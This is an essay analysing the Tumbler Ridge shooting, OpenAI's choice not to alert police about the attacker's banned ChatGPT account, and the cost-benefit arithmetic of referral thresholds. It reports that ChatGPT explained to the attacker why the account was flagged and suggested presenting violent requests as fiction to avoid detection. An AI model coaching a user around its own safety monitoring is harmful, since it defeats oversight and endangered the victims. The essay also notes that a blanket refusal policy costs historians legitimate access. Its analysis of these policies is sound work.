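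### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home. The attacker then shot dead five students and an educator at the local secondary school before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous summer for discussions of gun violence but had not told the police. The attacker later used a second account.

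Those facts are not in dispute. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) recounts further reporting by journalists. According to The Wall Street Journal, some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police after the ban, but the company decided against it. Mark Follman of Mother Jones, who read large parts of the conversations from both accounts, reports that ChatGPT explained to the attacker why the first account had been flagged and suggested presenting violent requests as fiction to avoid being flagged again.

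Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies the claims. If the allegation is true, the main fault was that people worried about the company's image made a decision that belonged to its safety staff, which would be a serious failing whatever the right threshold for alerting the police was.

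OpenAI says it has since become better at detecting people who return after a ban, and that it would refer the first account to the police under its current rules. It has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they never did, OpenAI needs more sensitive detection, but if they did and a reviewer let the account pass, it needs better review or a lower threshold.

The ban may also have made the attacker harder to watch. Someone who loses an account learns that the company monitors conversations, and can open another and write more carefully. Unless the company also refers the case to the police, it has alerted only the user.

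### What one missed attacker can show

In hindsight, OpenAI made a mistake by not referring this account, but the eight deaths alone don't establish that its threshold was too high. Judging the threshold requires knowing how many other accounts looked just as alarming to reviewers in the summer of 2025, and what their owners went on to do.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a referral would have had a one-in-ten chance of preventing the attack, and each of the eight lives is valued at $7 million. The expected benefit of referring the attacker is then $5.6 million. Suppose also that a mistaken referral costs $5,000 in police time and harm to the person. If one account in a group of similar ones belongs to an attacker, whether referring them all is worthwhile depends on the size of the group.

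| Similar accounts, including the attacker's | Expected benefit | Cost of mistaken referrals | Net benefit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $5.6 million | $0.5 million | $5.1 million |
| 1,000 | $5.6 million | $5 million | $0.6 million |
| 10,000 | $5.6 million | $50 million | −$44 million |
| 100,000 | $5.6 million | $500 million | −$494 million |

The shooting is the same in every row, so someone who knows only about the shooting can't tell whether OpenAI should have referred accounts like this one.

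Almost everyone OpenAI bans for violent conversations probably never hurts anybody, but that doesn't show that the old threshold was right. In the second row, 999 of the 1,000 people are harmless and the referrals are still worth making. With these numbers, referring an account is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-1,100 chance that its owner will carry out an attack like this.

If a wrong referral costs $50,000, perhaps because police sometimes break down a door, a referral is justified only if it has at least a one in 113 chance of being right, so OpenAI should not refer a group of 1,000.

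OpenAI could supply the missing count from the accounts it banned for violence that summer. Reviewers who don't know which one belonged to the attacker could sort them by how dangerous they seem, and the number in the same category as the attacker's would be a reasonable estimate of the group's size. Finding out whether any of the other users attacked someone would require police and court records, and some users would be impossible to identify.

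Even a perfect count of attacks might not show whether referrals are worthwhile. One attack among 1,000 similar users is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 210, and that range includes the rate at which referrals become worthwhile, one in 1,100. OpenAI would need to combine data from several attacks, or study less extreme violence, to learn where the threshold should be.

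OpenAI has said that it would now refer the account to the police, so its rule has changed. But a company under pressure after a disaster might easily lower its threshold too far. To judge the new rule, we need to know how many other people it would refer.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, the only period for which a total is public so far. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or type of threat. OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or how many users they were drawn from.

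Two hundred referrals in a quarter is one for every 5 million users if ChatGPT has a billion users, or one for every 2.5 million if it has half a billion. Even if every referral was mistaken, OpenAI wrongly reported only a minute share of its harmless users. This share alone doesn't show that the screening works, because it would be zero for a company that never reported anyone.

The low rate does suggest that referrals can reach only a small part of all violence. A billion people with a murder rate of five per 100,000 a year would commit about 12,500 murders in a quarter. Even if each of the 200 referrals prevented one murder, they would prevent less than 2% of the total. But most murderers presumably never mention their plans to a chatbot, so a fairer measure would be the share OpenAI reports among those who do.

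Suppose that 20 of the 200 referrals concerned people who would have attacked someone, which gives a PPV of 10%. If another 20 users discussed an attack on ChatGPT and carried it out without being referred, the sensitivity is 50%. If there were 180 such users instead of 20, it is 10%. The published total is the same in both cases, so we would need several other numbers to tell them apart and to judge the threshold.

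| Missing number | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Referrals in which police found a real plan | PPV of a referral |
| Users who discussed an attack and carried it out, with and without a referral | Sensitivity |
| Flags that reviewers dismissed | PPV of the software's flags |
| Accounts that OpenAI banned for violence but did not refer | How many more referrals a lower threshold would produce |
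| Referrals about people whom police were already watching | What the referrals added to ordinary police work |

OpenAI can't produce all of these numbers alone, because the police know how the cases ended. Even the police would find it difficult to produce the first number. If officers visit someone who then hurts nobody, they may have prevented an attack or troubled a person who was never going to commit one.

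OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, accused of discussing, over two months, how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August under conditions that included wearing an electronic bracelet and staying away from his son.

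If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over his side of the conversations without ChatGPT's replies, which might show whether he was making plans or taking part in a story. If he is innocent, his 54 days in custody show that a mistaken referral can cost far more than $5,000.

The case is also weak evidence about the 200. His detention began around 20 June, 54 days before 13 August, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began.

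OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, the report will include anonymised examples and relevant data, but the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Examples of success would leave out the failures, as did the stories governments told about telephone and passenger records.

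OpenAI is also introducing milder responses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a novelist's chat by mistake does far less harm than sending police to the novelist's house, so OpenAI can reasonably do it on much weaker suspicion. ChatGPT will also refuse to reconstruct past mass attacks for anyone, whether or not they seem suspicious and whatever their age or reason for asking. No innocent person can be accused of planning violence under this rule, but historians and journalists will lose access to the same details as would-be attackers.
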